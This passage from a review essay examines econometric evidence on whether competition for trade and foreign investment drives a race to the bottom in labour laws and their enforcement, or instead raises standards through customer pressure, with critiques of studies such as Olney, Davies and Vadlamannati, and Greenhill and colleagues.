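On the first column's figures, a country that loosened its rules by 10 per cent could expect about 2 per cent more affiliate sales overall and about 8 per cent more sales back to the United States. In that column, sales to the United States clearly respond more than local sales or sales to other foreign countries, and the difference between the latter two is not statistically significant. In a separate test by industry, using data from after 1998, stricter rules also go with lower sales in labour-intensive industries such as machinery and professional services, but have no detectable effect in the least labour-intensive ones, such as chemicals and food.

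This pattern makes Olney's finding more convincing than a simple correlation. A general improvement in a country's business climate could raise affiliate sales in the same years that its dismissal rules loosened, but to explain the pattern it would also have to favour exports to the United States and labour-intensive work.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Olney tests whether his two instruments are consistent with each other. He treats the results as reassuring, but for sales back to the United States, where the effect looks largest, the p-value is 0.027. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, which suggests that at least one of the instruments is invalid for these sales. A third method, which allows for sales persisting from year to year, gives a long-run figure of −1.32 for sales to the United States and no statistically significant effect on local sales.

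### Do rich countries follow each other?

Even if looser rules attract investment, governments may not compete by loosening them. Olney illustrates the fear of such competition with a 1993 dispute, when the American company Hoover moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon in France to Cambuslang in Scotland. Britain was advertising its flexible hiring and firing rules at the time, and the French government complained of "social dumping". Yet both countries are among those whose rules tightened most between 1985 and 2007.

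Olney tests for a general pattern by estimating how a country's employment protection responds to the previous year's average among the other countries. He calculates this average in three ways: weighting countries equally, by proximity, and by how much mobile American investment they host. The table gives the percentage change in a country's own index when the average rises by 1 per cent. Each row uses a different control for changes common to all countries.

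| Control for common changes | Equal weights | Nearby countries count more | Hosts of mobile investment count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One effect per decade | 1.84 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| One effect per five years | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| One effect per year | −15.13 | −0.30 (not significant) | −7.59 |

Olney bases his conclusion that countries undercut each other on the first row, and argues that the negative numbers in the last row are an artefact. He is clearly right about the estimate with equal weights. There, each country's competitors are all the other countries in the group, so once year effects remove the group's average, competitors' averages differ only because each leaves out the country's own score. Strict countries then seem to have lax competitors, and the coefficient has to be negative. Weighting by distance reduces this problem because it makes countries' competitors differ in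 other ways too. The distance-weighted estimate is indistinguishable from zero, though the remaining bias could be offsetting a modest positive response.

The estimates in the first row are suspiciously large. If every government responded to a 1 per cent cut by its competitors with a 1.84 per cent cut, and the others then responded to that, a 1 per cent cut everywhere would grow to roughly 20 per cent within five years. The average index fell by 17 per cent in 22 years. The coefficients shrink as the time controls become finer, as one would expect if part of the estimate reflects a gradual loosening that many governments made for similar reasons.

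Olney tries to rule out a common trend by using each competitor's politics and union membership as instruments for its rules. The three versions give estimates between 1.6 and 2.9, and two are larger than the estimates without instruments. He takes this as a sign that a common trend isn't inflating his results, but these figures imply an even faster spiral. Olney also acknowledges in a footnote that governments may learn from their neighbours that looser rules help the economy. Like yardstick competition, this would make countries follow each other without any contest for investment.

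Olney's evidence that mobile investment responds to dismissal rules is therefore considerably stronger than his evidence that governments undercut each other. All of the evidence comes from OECD members, few of them poor. He thinks the effects might be larger in a more varied sample, but he could not check because he had no employment protection data for most poor countries.

### Countries that export the same things

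The political scientist Zhiyuan Wang comes closer to Chan and Ross's claim in a 2018 article on labour rights from 1994 to 2009. He argues that competition for FDI and exports, and against imports, gives governments a reason to copy each other's cuts to labour protection.

Wang's spatial lag gives more weight to countries with a similar mix of exports. For a clothing exporter such as Bangladesh, another clothing exporter would count more than an oil producer, even one with a much larger economy. According to Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, the weights, which Wang also used in a 2017 article, compare exports across the ten broadest categories of the United Nations' trade classification. They consider these categories too coarse.

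Wang finds that labour practices in competing countries move together and have worsened worldwide, while labour laws are largely independent of competitors' laws and fluctuate more. He argues that rewriting a labour law does a government serious political and reputational harm, whereas it can let practices worsen more quietly. He reports similar results with Mosley and Uno's data. Davies and Vadlamannati also found that countries follow each other more in practices than in laws.

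Wang leaves country effects out of his estimates because he thinks they would bias the results of his statistical method. Without them, countries with similar exports may seem to follow each other when they are alike for reasons unrelated to competition. For example, China and Vietnam both exported clothing and had one-party governments that did not allow independent unions, but neither government needed to copy the other's policy. To show a race, Wang would need evidence that when one country's practices worsen, its competitors' practices worsen afterwards.

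Democracies might resist competitive pressure better than autocracies, because workers can vote against a government that weakens their rights. Wang's article on autocracies, which covers the same years, finds differences even among undemocratic governments. The extent to which an autocracy has institutions such as parties and a legislature affects how its labour laws respond to downward pressure from competitors, but makes no difference to its practices. This fits his view that a government must go through a political process to change a law, but not to leave it unenforced.

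In his later work *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang (2020) moves further from the idea of a race in legislation. He argues that governments under pressure to cut legal protections rarely do so, because it would hurt them politically, and instead sign preferential trade agreements, which bring economic gains without changing the labour code.

Olney's results on dismissal rules need not contradict this, even if some of the copying he finds between governments is real. Collective rights are among the ILO's core standards, so a government that repeals them invites international criticism. Protection against dismissal isn't a core standard, so a government can shorten notice periods or allow more temporary contracts without being accused of violating human rights.

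## The case that competition weakens enforcement more than law

Davies and Vadlamannati drew a similar contrast between labour practices and labour laws several years before Wang, in what they believed was the first test for a race to the bottom in labour standards. Their November 2011 draft, which they revised and published in 2013, uses Mosley and Uno's index for 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They conclude that governments compete for foreign investment mainly by failing to enforce their labour laws, and less by weakening them.

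### The equation and its weights

Their equation adds two terms to the usual one with a spatial lag:

$$L_{i,t} = \rho \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij,t}\, L_{j,t} + \gamma L_{i,t-1} + \beta X_{i,t} + \alpha_i + \delta t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The γ term is the country's own score in the previous year, which matters because labour rights change slowly. The δ term is a straight-line trend, which replaces year effects. The controls in X include income, growth, trade, democracy and the government's ideology.

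Davies and Vadlamannati weight each competitor by its share of the combined GDP of all the other countries in the sample. They expect governments to watch large economies, and reason that large economies attract more FDI, so more investment is likely to move when one of them changes its standards. They also try weighting by GDP per person and by openness (exports plus imports relative to GDP), but trust these weights less because high incomes usually mean high wages, and a company that can easily export to a country has less need to invest there.

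None of the three sets of weights reflects what countries produce. China counts for almost as much in Botswana's spatial lag as in Vietnam's, although Vietnam competes with China much more closely.

Ordinary regression would be unreliable here because competitors also respond to the country in question, which creates reverse causation. Including the previous year's score causes a similar problem because that score already reflects the country's own baseline. Davies and Vadlamannati therefore use system GMM (generalised method of moments), which estimates the equation in levels and year-to-year changes together and uses instruments for the problematic terms.

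Some of Davies and Vadlamannati's instruments are scores from three and five years earlier, which this year's events can't have caused. The others are weighted averages of the competitors' own characteristics, including the government's ideology, which Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also use. Some of these characteristics, such as economic growth, are less convincing instruments because growth in a large economy affects its trading partners directly. The instruments failed a standard test of validity when Davies and Vadlamannati also used scores from two years earlier, but the main estimate, which leaves those scores out, passes.

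### What they found

In the 2011 draft, ρ is 0.41 with the GDP weights. If every other country's score fell by one point, a country could expect its own score to fall by 0.41 points in the same year. The combined score for laws and practices runs from 0 to 37 in this sample, with an average of about 26. The spatial lag typically varies by 2.4 points (one standard deviation), and a fall of that size would lower a country's own score by about one point, or 3.8 per cent of the average. A country also loses about one point when the reports record one more type of violation from the mildest group.

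The table shows the draft's estimates of ρ. The figures in brackets are the percentage fall in a country's own score after a one-standard-deviation fall in the spatial lag.

| Weights | Combined score | Practices | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.41 (3.8%) | 0.37 (3.0%) | 0.13 (not significant) |
| GDP per person | 0.97 (6.1%) | 1.10 (5.6%) | 0.93 (2.3%) |
| Openness | 0.36 (2.5%) | 0.47 (2.6%) | 0.69 (2.2%) |

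Practices respond to competitors' practices with all three sets of weights, while laws respond to competitors' laws with only two. This contrast is weaker than it looks. With the openness weights, ρ is larger for laws than for practices, and the percentage effects are nearly the same. With the GDP weights, the margin of error for laws extends to about 0.34, close to the estimate for practices. The GDP-weighted average of competitors' laws also varied only half as much as that of their practices, so there was less variation to respond to.

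The estimates near or above 1 can't be taken literally. If ρ were above 1, each government would cut its standards by more than its rivals had, and standards would never stabilize. Davies and Vadlamannati give this as one reason to prefer the GDP weights.

The draft also splits the sample into groups and counts only countries in the same group as competitors. In this table, "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

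| Group | Combined score | Practices | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards below the median | 0.45 | 0.47 | n.s. |
| Standards above the median | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Income below the median | n.s. | 0.23 | n.s. |
| Income above the median | 0.39 | 0.43 | n.s. |
| Latin America | 0.25 | 0.20 | n.s. |
| Middle East and North Africa | n.s. | 0.46 | n.s. |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
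| Europe | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |

The effect is strongest among countries whose standards were already low, where a one-standard-deviation fall in the spatial lag goes with a 5.1 per cent fall in the combined score. High-standard countries respond a little to low-standard ones, with a fall of 1.7 per cent, but low-standard countries don't respond to high-standard ones.

However, countries followed each other more in the richer half of the sample than in the poorer half, which does not fit Chan and Ross's account of a race among the poorest exporters. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that the two groups may compete for different kinds of investment, since companies that need only unskilled labour tend to invest in poor countries.

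Asia fits least well. Chan located the floor of the race in China, but all three Asian estimates are negative, between −0.21 and −0.27, so scores tended to rise when competitors' scores fell. When Davies and Vadlamannati drop China, the estimates for the combined score and for laws are no longer statistically significant, and when they also drop India, none of the three is. There is therefore no evidence of a race among the smaller Asian countries, but the sample is small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

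For the groups split by standards and by income, the instruments pass the validity test with a p-value of 1.000 every time. A value this high is a known symptom of using too many instruments for the sample size, which leaves the test unable to detect bad ones. Davies and Vadlamannati acknowledge the problem and say they found similar results with far fewer instruments.

The published article, *A race to the bottom in labor standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years. It again finds that countries follow each other more in practices than in laws, and that the effect is strongest among developing countries with weak standards. It also finds competition among developed countries, which the draft could hardly test for because it included only a few OECD members, such as Mexico and South Korea.

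### How far would a cut spread?

Suppose some common event, such as a debt crisis, lowers every country's score by one point. With a ρ of 0.41 and weights that add up to one, each government responds to the others' fall with a further 0.41 points, then responds to that with 0.17, then 0.07, and so on. The total for the year is

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.41} \approx 1.7$$

Competition would thus account for 0.7 of the 1.7 points.

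Davies and Vadlamannati did not calculate what happens in later years, because it depends on how the weights change. But the weights don't matter if every country suffers the same shock. Their estimate of γ is 0.75, so three quarters of the fall carries over to the next year, when governments' reactions multiply it by 1.7 again. Since 0.75 times 1.7 is more than 1, the fall keeps growing. It would reach 2.1 points after one year and about 5.6 after five, without any new shock. This is implausible, so the estimate of 0.41 for ρ is probably too high. With a ρ of 0.2, at the bottom of the margin of error, the fall would shrink over time. It would also shrink with the estimates for practices alone, though only just.

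The estimate might be too high because the spatial lag may pick up declines that competition didn't cause. Adding the lag to the equation changes the trend in the combined score from a fall of 0.29 points a year to a rise of 0.10, so the lag absorbs the whole decline. Each country's competitors are all the other countries, weighted by GDP, which makes the lag almost the same for every country in a given year, much like a world average. Any worldwide decline that didn't follow a straight line would therefore look like competition. If year effects replace the trend, ρ becomes strongly negative.

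Davies and Vadlamannati reply that ρ must measure more than a shared trend, because standards fell at similar rates in every group of countries but ρ is positive in only some of them. This is a reasonable defence of the differences between groups, but it does not show how much of the 0.41 is due to competition.

The equation does allow trade to lower standards directly, which is closer to the shift that Im and McLaren think researchers should look for, but the effect is tiny. A rise in trade from 60 to 80 per cent of GDP goes with a fall of about 0.1 points in the same year, and about 0.4 points in the long run if competitors' scores don't change.

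### Why keep a law and stop applying it?

An employer who underpays workers can weigh the saving against the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the fine is $1,000 and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the expected penalty is $100. A government that halves the number of inspections cuts this to about $50. Halving the fine would have the same effect but would require changing the law.

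Weakening the law also hurts a government politically, as Wang describes. Ronconi and Raphael (2024), in *Measuring Effective Labor Regulation in the Less Developed World*, cite evidence that most workers in poorer countries support minimum wages and severance pay, including workers without a formal job. They also note that voters notice a change in the labour code more easily than a fall in inspections, while firms know whether an inspector has come. A government can therefore please voters with a strict code and employers with lax inspection. Ronconi and Raphael quote a study of post-Soviet countries in which policymakers chose weaker enforcement because openly taking rights away might have led to mass protests.

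Davies and Vadlamannati stress that governments may pass worker-friendly laws to "put on a good face" for an international audience while allowing firms to bypass them. In their estimates, ratifying ILO conventions on unions is associated with better laws but worse practices, which would fit this explanation.

The political scientist Carnes describes a similar gap in Latin America, where labour laws remained surprisingly strong through the liberalising reforms of the 1980s and 1990s but enforcement was uneven.

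But a government may neglect enforcement for reasons that have nothing to do with foreign competitors. It may lack money, or its inspectors may take bribes. Dewey and Ronconi (2023), in *Weberian Civil Service and Labor Enforcement*, distinguish these cases from deliberate non-enforcement, and argue that even deliberate non-enforcement often comes from short time horizons. Enforcement can quickly destroy informal jobs and bankrupt firms that survive by evading the law. The benefits, new formal jobs and greater respect for the law, take longer to appear, often until after the next election.

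A comparison of countries around 2011 measured enforcement with an index that combines the number of labour inspectors with the penalties for breaking the minimum wage. Countries scored higher if they hired civil servants on merit and protected them from political turnover. Because the comparison covers a single point in time, it can't show whether a country's enforcement weakened in response to a rival's. But it does offer a plausible explanation, other than a race to the bottom, for why enforcement is weak in so many poor countries.

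Governments sometimes weaken the law too. Ronconi and Raphael cite a 2023 study by Messerschmidt and Janz, which found that poorer countries' governments tended to improve legal rights that cost foreign investors nothing directly, such as collective bargaining, but cut standards with an immediate cost, such as overtime pay. Mosley and Uno's laws score doesn't capture cuts in overtime pay, because it covers only collective rights. Davies and Vadlamannati concede in the 2013 article, in a passage that Janz and Messerschmidt quote, that a country's true policy also includes an "unobserved measure (such as working conditions)". Competition might therefore weaken some laws substantially without affecting their results.

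### Is a bad practices score a sign of weak enforcement?

Davies and Vadlamannati's conclusion about enforcement depends on treating the practices score as a measure of enforcement. However, the score does not include inspections, and it also falls when police arrest strike leaders.

The score could also fall because workers complain more. Davies and Vadlamannati argue that laws should then have improved while recorded violations rose, but both scores fell. A surge in workers' demands is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline.

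More thorough reporting is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the State Department's reports became longer over the years, coders would find more kinds of violation in every country at once. Laws scores would change less, since even a short report would mention a ban on strikes. Better reporting could therefore make practices scores move together across countries more than laws scores do, much as competition in enforcement would.

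Researchers count recorded violations because, as *Measuring Trade Union Rights Through Violations Recorded in Textual Sources* notes, there is no good data on whether workers can actually exercise union rights. *Globalization and Labor Standards Around the World* (2015) instead uses surveys of the public and of experts in 96 countries to build one measure of union rights and another of how well governments monitor and enforce labour rules. The two measures are highly correlated, with some important exceptions. The correlation gives some support to using respect for union rights as a rough guide to enforcement when comparing countries. It doesn't show that the two rise and fall together within a country over time, as Davies and Vadlamannati's method requires.

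### Counting inspectors and visits

A more direct approach is to count inspectors, inspections and fines. Ronconi and Raphael report averages from a dataset covering 197 countries and territories, with most figures from around 2010 to 2012.

| Income level | Inspectors per 100,000 workers | Inspections per 100,000 workers per year | Typical fine for breaking the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.25 | 10 | $128 |
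| Lower middle | 5.4 | 372 | $264 |
| Upper middle | 9.8 | 624 | $1,360 |
| High | 12.2 | 1,378 | $2,194 |

On these averages, an inspector in a low-income country makes about eight visits a year, compared with more than a hundred in a high-income country. The gap could well reflect a shortage of vehicles or training, but Ronconi and Raphael found little data on either.

They also report that countries with more protective labour codes tend to enforce them less, so a ranking based only on the codes would place some of the least protected workers among the best protected.

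Labour inspections usually improve compliance. In Argentina, compliance fell in the 1990s when inspections fell, and Brazilian cities with more inspection had better compliance. But studies of South Africa and Peru found no effect. In Peru, firms seem to have responded to inspections by shrinking, since smaller firms face looser rules and lower fines.

The most direct evidence that trade weakens enforcement comes from *Globalization, Domestic Institutions, and Enforcement of Labor Law* (Ronconi 2012), a study of Latin American countries in the 1990s and 2000s. Governments carried out fewer inspections as their economies became more open to trade. Left-wing and more democratic governments tended to inspect more. Ronconi considers the trade result consistent with a race to the bottom, though the inspection data don't show which rules governments stopped enforcing.

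Ronconi's result avoids the main weakness of the practices score, because inspections are acts of enforcement and don't depend on foreign observers' reports. But it relates a country's inspections to its own openness and doesn't show that the government was responding to its competitors. Latin American governments often opened up to trade in the same years that they cut public spending, so they could have cut inspections to save money rather than to compete with other exporters.

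Trade deals have also coincided with more labour inspection in Latin America. In *U.S. Free Trade Agreements and Enforcement of Labor Law in Latin America*, Dewan and Ronconi (2018) compare countries before and after they signed an agreement with the United States, using countries that didn't sign as a benchmark. In an earlier version, they estimated that signing increased the number of inspectors by 20 per cent and inspections by 60 per cent. In the published article, they stress large differences between the signatories and find no sign of an improvement in Mexico after the North American Free Trade Agreement. They suggest that the strictness of an agreement and US spending on enforcement both make a difference.

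*Professionalization and Probity in a Patrimonial State* (Schrank, 2009) describes how officials in the Dominican Republic responded to foreign pressure by strengthening a professional inspectorate. The government recruited inspectors by competitive examination and gave them secure jobs, and the number of inspections rose.

*The Enforcement of Labor Law in the Developing World* (2012) finds that inspectors in 72 developing countries were more likely to visit larger firms. One might expect the opposite if governments were relaxing enforcement to please exporters and foreign investors, since large firms are the most likely to export. Ronconi and Raphael add that inspectors mostly ignore unregistered firms, where violations are more common. Among registered firms, however, inspectors are less likely to visit those with many low-skilled workers, which would describe many clothing factories. The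 pattern looks more like inspectors going where firms are easy to find than a policy of sparing exporters, though it can't rule out such a policy in particular industries.

Testing for a race in enforcement would require inspection figures for many competing countries over many years. As of January 2024, the ILO's statistical database covered inspectors and inspections in only 83 countries, most of them developed. Chinese cities, which compete with each other for investment, are a partial substitute. Ronconi and Raphael cite a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, which found strong evidence that the main cities followed each other in setting and enforcing minimum wages between 2004 and 2012. This is a closer test of competition in enforcement than Davies and Vadlamannati could carry out, but it covers competition within only one country. Chinese minimum wages were rising quickly in those years,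 so the cities may have been following each other upwards.

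## The case that trade and investment raise standards

Countries can also follow each other in raising standards, as the Chinese cities may have done with minimum wages. Some researchers go further and argue that trade and foreign investment themselves raise standards. Much of their cross-country evidence comes from Mosley and Uno's index for 1985 to 2002, which also provides much of the evidence for a race to the bottom.

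### How trade could help workers

The most familiar argument is that trade raises incomes and richer workers want better treatment, as in Im and McLaren's model of working conditions. Supporters of trade add that economic development can lead to political reform, and they often point to East Asia, where regulation improved as exports grew. But the data on union rights don't fit this argument well. Among 90 developing countries, Greenhill and colleagues found that doubling income per person was associated with a labour-law score about 0.3 points lower a year later. They suggest that richer countries are more industrialised and so generate more reports of violations. This could explain a lower score for practices more easily than one for laws, since a ban on strikes remains law however many factories a country has.

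Multinationals may also bring better practices that local firms copy. Greenhill and colleagues cite Doug Guthrie's research in China, where companies that supplied multinationals, or hoped to, set up formal grievance procedures. Reformers in the Chinese government used globalisation to argue for changes at home. Foreign investors might also press a government to respect the rule of law, or prefer countries with a skilled workforce, where workers' rights tend to be better.

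Companies that own no factories abroad can still set rules for their suppliers. In 2008 Nike had fewer than 25,000 employees, but its suppliers employed about 700,000 people in more than 700 factories. After allegations of abuse at supplier factories in the 1990s, Nike adopted a code of conduct and began auditing them. A World Bank study estimated in 2003 that about 1,000 such codes existed. Audits have a weakness when the factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Gay Seidman, who studied Rugmark, a scheme against child labour in the Indian carpet industry, identified this problem and found little evidence that the scheme had changed labour practices much. Studies of individual factories are better than cross-country data for testing whether codes affect orders and conditions.

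Governments of importing countries can also attach conditions to market access. Since 1984 the United States has offered lower tariffs to poorer countries partly on condition that they take steps to protect workers' rights. By 2000 it had carried out about 100 labour reviews, covering 42 countries, and suspended the lower tariffs for 13. From 1999 to 2004 it also let Cambodia export more clothing to the US in return for enforcing its own labour law, and ILO monitors checked the factories.

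### Vogel's California effect

Vogel's history of car emissions shows how a foreign market could raise standards without such a bargain between governments. By the 1980s German carmakers had adapted their cars to California's limits, because half of their exports to the United States went there. Having paid for cleaner cars, they didn't want to compete at home against cheaper and dirtier ones. They joined Germany's environmental movement in lobbying for strict limits in Germany and the rest of the European Community. Germany was a large market too, so carmakers elsewhere in Europe then had to adapt.

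The effect therefore depends on companies coming to support strict standards they once opposed. Once German carmakers had met the strict standard, they wanted their rivals to meet it too. A clothing exporter that already respects its workers' right to organise might likewise want its government to require this of every factory, especially if a scandal at one factory would reduce orders for all of them.

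Greenhill and colleagues take three conditions from Vogel's account:

- The market has to be large, as California's was.
- The market has to have strong domestic pressure for high standards. California had a powerful environmental lobby, and a large market without one might have spread lax limits instead.
- The rule has to apply to the product. California regulated what came out of a car's exhaust, not how workers built the car.

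Labour rights met the condition about market size during the years of the study, since rich countries bought most of what poor countries exported. Rich countries also face some domestic pressure from human rights groups, which care about foreign workers, and from trade unions, which want to protect their own members from cheap imports. But labour rights fail the condition about products. An inspector can test a car's exhaust but can't tell from a shirt whether the factory sacked its union organisers. World Trade Organization rules also generally stop governments from excluding goods because of how workers were treated, except for goods made with prison labour.

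A carmaker spends less building one clean model for every market than building two, so California's emissions rules also affected cars sold elsewhere. A clothing brand has less to save by using the same kind of factory for every market, because it could order from a unionised supplier for customers who care about labour standards and from a non-union one for the rest.

Rules about production sometimes spread, however. Prakash and another political scientist, Matthew Potoski, found in 2006 that companies adopt ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, more often in countries whose export customers have adopted it widely. An exporter can prove it meets this standard with a certificate. A labour code is almost as easy to check, because anyone can read it. Greenhill and colleagues therefore expected a country's customers to influence its labour laws more than its labour practices.

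### Investment and trade point in different directions

The first results from the index, in Mosley and Uno's *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?* (2007), were mixed. In 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, collective labour rights were better where FDI inflows were higher, which fits a climb to the top, but worse where countries depended more on trade, which fits a race to the bottom. Domestic institutions and the rights in neighbouring countries also mattered.

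Mosley's later book suggests why trade and investment might have opposite effects. According to The Monkey Cage's summary, *More on Trade and Labor Rights* (2012), a company that owns a factory expects to stay for years, and activists know whom to blame for abuses there. Subcontractors compete mainly on cost for short-term orders, and it is often hard to tell who is responsible for their workers. FDI would include only production that a company owns, while trade would also include much subcontracted work.

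According to Greenhill and colleagues, Eric Neumayer and Indra de Soysa found in 2006 that countries more open to trade had better union rights, the opposite of Mosley and Uno's result.

The evidence that FDI raises standards is also weaker than it first appears. Greenhill and colleagues, who included Mosley, describe the benefits of FDI as relatively uncontested, but their own estimates don't show any. They used the same index for the same years and the same number of countries, but treated laws and practices separately and added a measure of customers' standards. In their estimates, total trade has no statistically significant effect on laws or practices, and FDI has none on laws. Higher FDI goes with slightly worse scores for practices after one year and has no detectable effect after two or three.

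### Whom a country sells to

Greenhill and colleagues argue that researchers had been asking the wrong question. A country that sells mostly to Germany faces different pressures from one that sells as much to a country with few labour rights, but total trade treats the two alike. Their "bilateral trade context" is therefore a spatial lag built from a country's customers instead of its competitors:

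$$C_i = \sum_j L_j \times \frac{X_{ij}}{X_i}$$

Here *L* is the labour score of customer country *j*, *X* with two subscripts is country *i*'s exports to *j*, and *X* with one subscript is country *i*'s total exports. For example, Honduras sent 50 per cent of its exports to the United States in 2002, 12 per cent to El Salvador and 7 per cent to Guatemala. The average score for laws among its customers, including the smaller customers, was 22.7, and its own score was 17.5.

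They then estimated how a country's own score responds to this average, controlling for its score in the previous year, income, population, democracy, civil war, total trade, FDI and trade agreements with human rights clauses. The table shows how many points a country's score rises when its customers' average is one point higher.

| Score | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
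| Laws | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Practices | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.13 |

Mauritius sold mainly to Britain, France and the United States, and its customers' scores for laws averaged 25.6. The one-year estimate implies that with Mauritius's customers, Honduras would have scored about 0.6 points higher the following year. About 64 per cent of a country's score carries over from one year to the next, so the gain would build up to about 1.6 points if nothing else changed. A country gains roughly that much by lifting one restriction, such as a rule that unions need government permission to strike.

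Greenhill and colleagues call this a high degree of sensitivity because they compare the coefficient of about 0.3 with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for labour laws. But in their summary statistics, 2.3 is the standard deviation of the customers' average, and the standard deviation of labour laws is 5.7. If the estimate is right, the effect is therefore modest. A one-standard-deviation improvement in customers' laws goes with a rise of about 0.7 points after three years, or an eighth of a standard deviation of labour laws.

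### How well the result holds up

Good labour laws could attract good customers, rather than the other way round, so Greenhill and colleagues also ran their analysis with predicted exports in place of actual ones. The result for laws hardly changed. It also held with year effects and controls for the labour rights of countries with the same language, religion or colonial history. The result for practices was much less robust. With year effects, the three-year estimate fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

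The biggest weakness is how they handle differences between countries. They used random effects rather than country effects, and so assumed that whatever makes one country's baseline differ from another's is unrelated to its customers, income and other measured traits. They admit this may be unrealistic. When they switched to country effects, the customers' average was statistically significant only after they dropped income and population from the equation.

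The article's reason for avoiding country effects is sensible. Income and population change slowly, so their influence is hard to separate from country effects, and customers differ much more between countries than over time. But income and population both rose steadily while labour scores fell, so dropping income and population removes two explanations for the decline. The customers' average score fell too, and it could pick up some of the decline simply because both were falling. The article reports no estimate that combines country effects, year effects and the full set of controls. The evidence therefore mostly shows that developing countries with strict customers have stricter labour laws than similar countries with lax ones. It provides much less support for the claim that a country's laws improve after it finds stricter customers.

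The positive coefficient could also partly reflect falling standards, since a significant minority of the countries in the sample sold mainly to markets with lower standards than their own. Greenhill and colleagues doubt that these governments would weaken their laws to match, because nobody asks an exporting country to repeal its labour laws. This argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

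They conclude that selling to strict countries should have softened the general decline in standards. Their estimates support this when the comparison is with selling to lax countries. But the average standard among the median country's customers fell between 1985 and 2002, so the same estimates imply that this fall made the typical country's decline slightly worse.

Trade agreements, like customers' standards, had more effect on laws than on practices. Countries in agreements with enforceable human rights conditions scored about 0.9 points higher on laws a year later, with no detectable difference in practices. Countries in agreements with unenforceable conditions scored about 0.7 points lower on practices after a year. Greenhill and colleagues suspect that governments with poor records choose such agreements. Only about 2 per cent of the observations involved enforceable conditions, so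 the result for laws depends on few cases.

### A tipping point?

The straight-line estimate assumes that every extra point in customers' standards matters equally. Cao, Greenhill and Prakash (2012), in *Where Is the Tipping Point?*, argue that mild pressure may have no effect. They studied abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, not labour rights, in 136 countries from 1982 to 2004. These practices are often deeply rooted in a country's politics and customs, so the researchers expected governments to change them only under strong pressure.

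Their main measure scores each government's treatment of its citizens from 0 to 8. They divided countries by whether their customers' average score was above or below a cut-off, matched otherwise similar countries, and compared their records. They then repeated this with different cut-offs. They found strong support for a threshold, with exports linked to better treatment of citizens provided that the customers' average score was high enough.

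The data are most limited for the strictest customers. With a cut-off of 7.1, only 388 of the 2,528 observations remained after matching, and with 7.2 only 274. The estimated effect was still positive at that level, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out zero.

If labour rights also have a threshold, a country with very strict customers could shift a tenth of its exports to a lax market without consequences, while the same shift could do serious damage in a country near the threshold. Greenhill and colleagues' average of 0.2 or 0.3 would then be too high for some countries and too low for others. But union rights may not respond to trade in the same way as protection from torture, because a government can pass a union law to please foreign buyers without giving up much power, while ending torture may require it to change how its police and army work.

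### When the customer is China

A California effect should work in reverse if exporters switch to a large market with weak labour rights. *The Shanghai Effect* (Adolph, Quince and Prakash, 2016) tested this with 49 African countries as their exports to China grew. China received the lowest of three grades on an index of worker rights every year from 1985 to 2010.

China meets Vogel's condition about size but has little domestic pressure for high standards abroad. It has no independent unions, few activist groups that could shame an importer, and no free press to report on African mines. Its government also tends not to interfere in its trading partners' affairs. Adolph and colleagues consider two ways in which this could lower African standards. Chinese buyers might press suppliers so hard on price that the suppliers lower their standards, or growing Chinese demand might reduce the influence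 of European and American buyers, so that standards fall back to what African countries' own politics would produce.

Adolph and colleagues estimate that a one-point fall in the average labour-practices score of an African country's export customers goes with a 0.15-point fall in the country's own score a year later. The estimate for labour laws is 0.12 points, which isn't statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.10).

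Adolph and colleagues estimated a weaker effect on laws than on practices, whereas Greenhill and colleagues estimated a stronger one. Greenhill and colleagues had expected laws to respond more because governments find them easier to change. Adolph and colleagues were not surprised by their own result, because activists care more about practices and some laws are only for show. Prakash worked on both studies. The African estimates are too close together to show a real difference, but if the theory can explain either order, the order is weak evidence for it.

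### What China replaces

Adolph and colleagues show that the effect of selling more to China depends on who would otherwise have bought the goods. They imagine a country that exports ten units. Two go to a lax country that scores 10 for labour practices, two to China, which they score at 15 for illustration, two to a country that scores 24, and four to one that scores 27.5. The average score, weighted by exports, is 20.8. The table shows what happens when the country sells China one more unit.

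| Where the extra unit comes from | Customers' new average | Eventual change in the country's own practices score |
|---|---|---|
| New production | 20.3 | −0.2 |
| Proportional cuts in sales to all other customers | 20.1 | −0.2 |
| Sales to the laxest customer | 21.3 | +0.2 |
| Sales to the strictest customer | 19.6 | −0.4 |

The last column multiplies the change in the average by 0.33, the long-run effect their estimates imply (0.15 / (1 − 0.55), where 0.55 is the share of the score that carries over each year). This calculation ignores any separate effect of total trade. Selling to China can improve a country's trade context if China replaces a buyer with a worse score.

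They then simulated how labour practices in real countries between 1995 and 2002 would have changed if exports to China had already been at their 2009 level. If those exports had replaced sales to high-standard customers such as the United States and European Union members, nine of 43 countries would have lost half a point or more. If they had replaced sales to the customers with the lowest standards, few countries would have changed much. The largest simulated declines were in Mauritania, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia. China bought 45 per cent of Mauritania's exports and 46 per cent of Zambia's.

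Adolph and colleagues did not identify which customers China replaced, which they say would be a large project in itself. Their estimate for China alone is 0.38, compared with 0.18 for all other customers, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from either 0.18 or zero. The "Shanghai effect" is therefore an extrapolation from how African countries respond to their customers in general. The result holds when country effects are included, but that model leaves out income and population, as does the one with country effects in Greenhill and colleagues' article.

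Mosley and Uno's index stops just before the boom in exports to China, so Adolph and colleagues repeated the analysis with the three-grade index, which runs to 2010. The estimate was again positive (p = 0.08), and nearly the same countries appeared most affected.

### If more exports go to countries with weak rights

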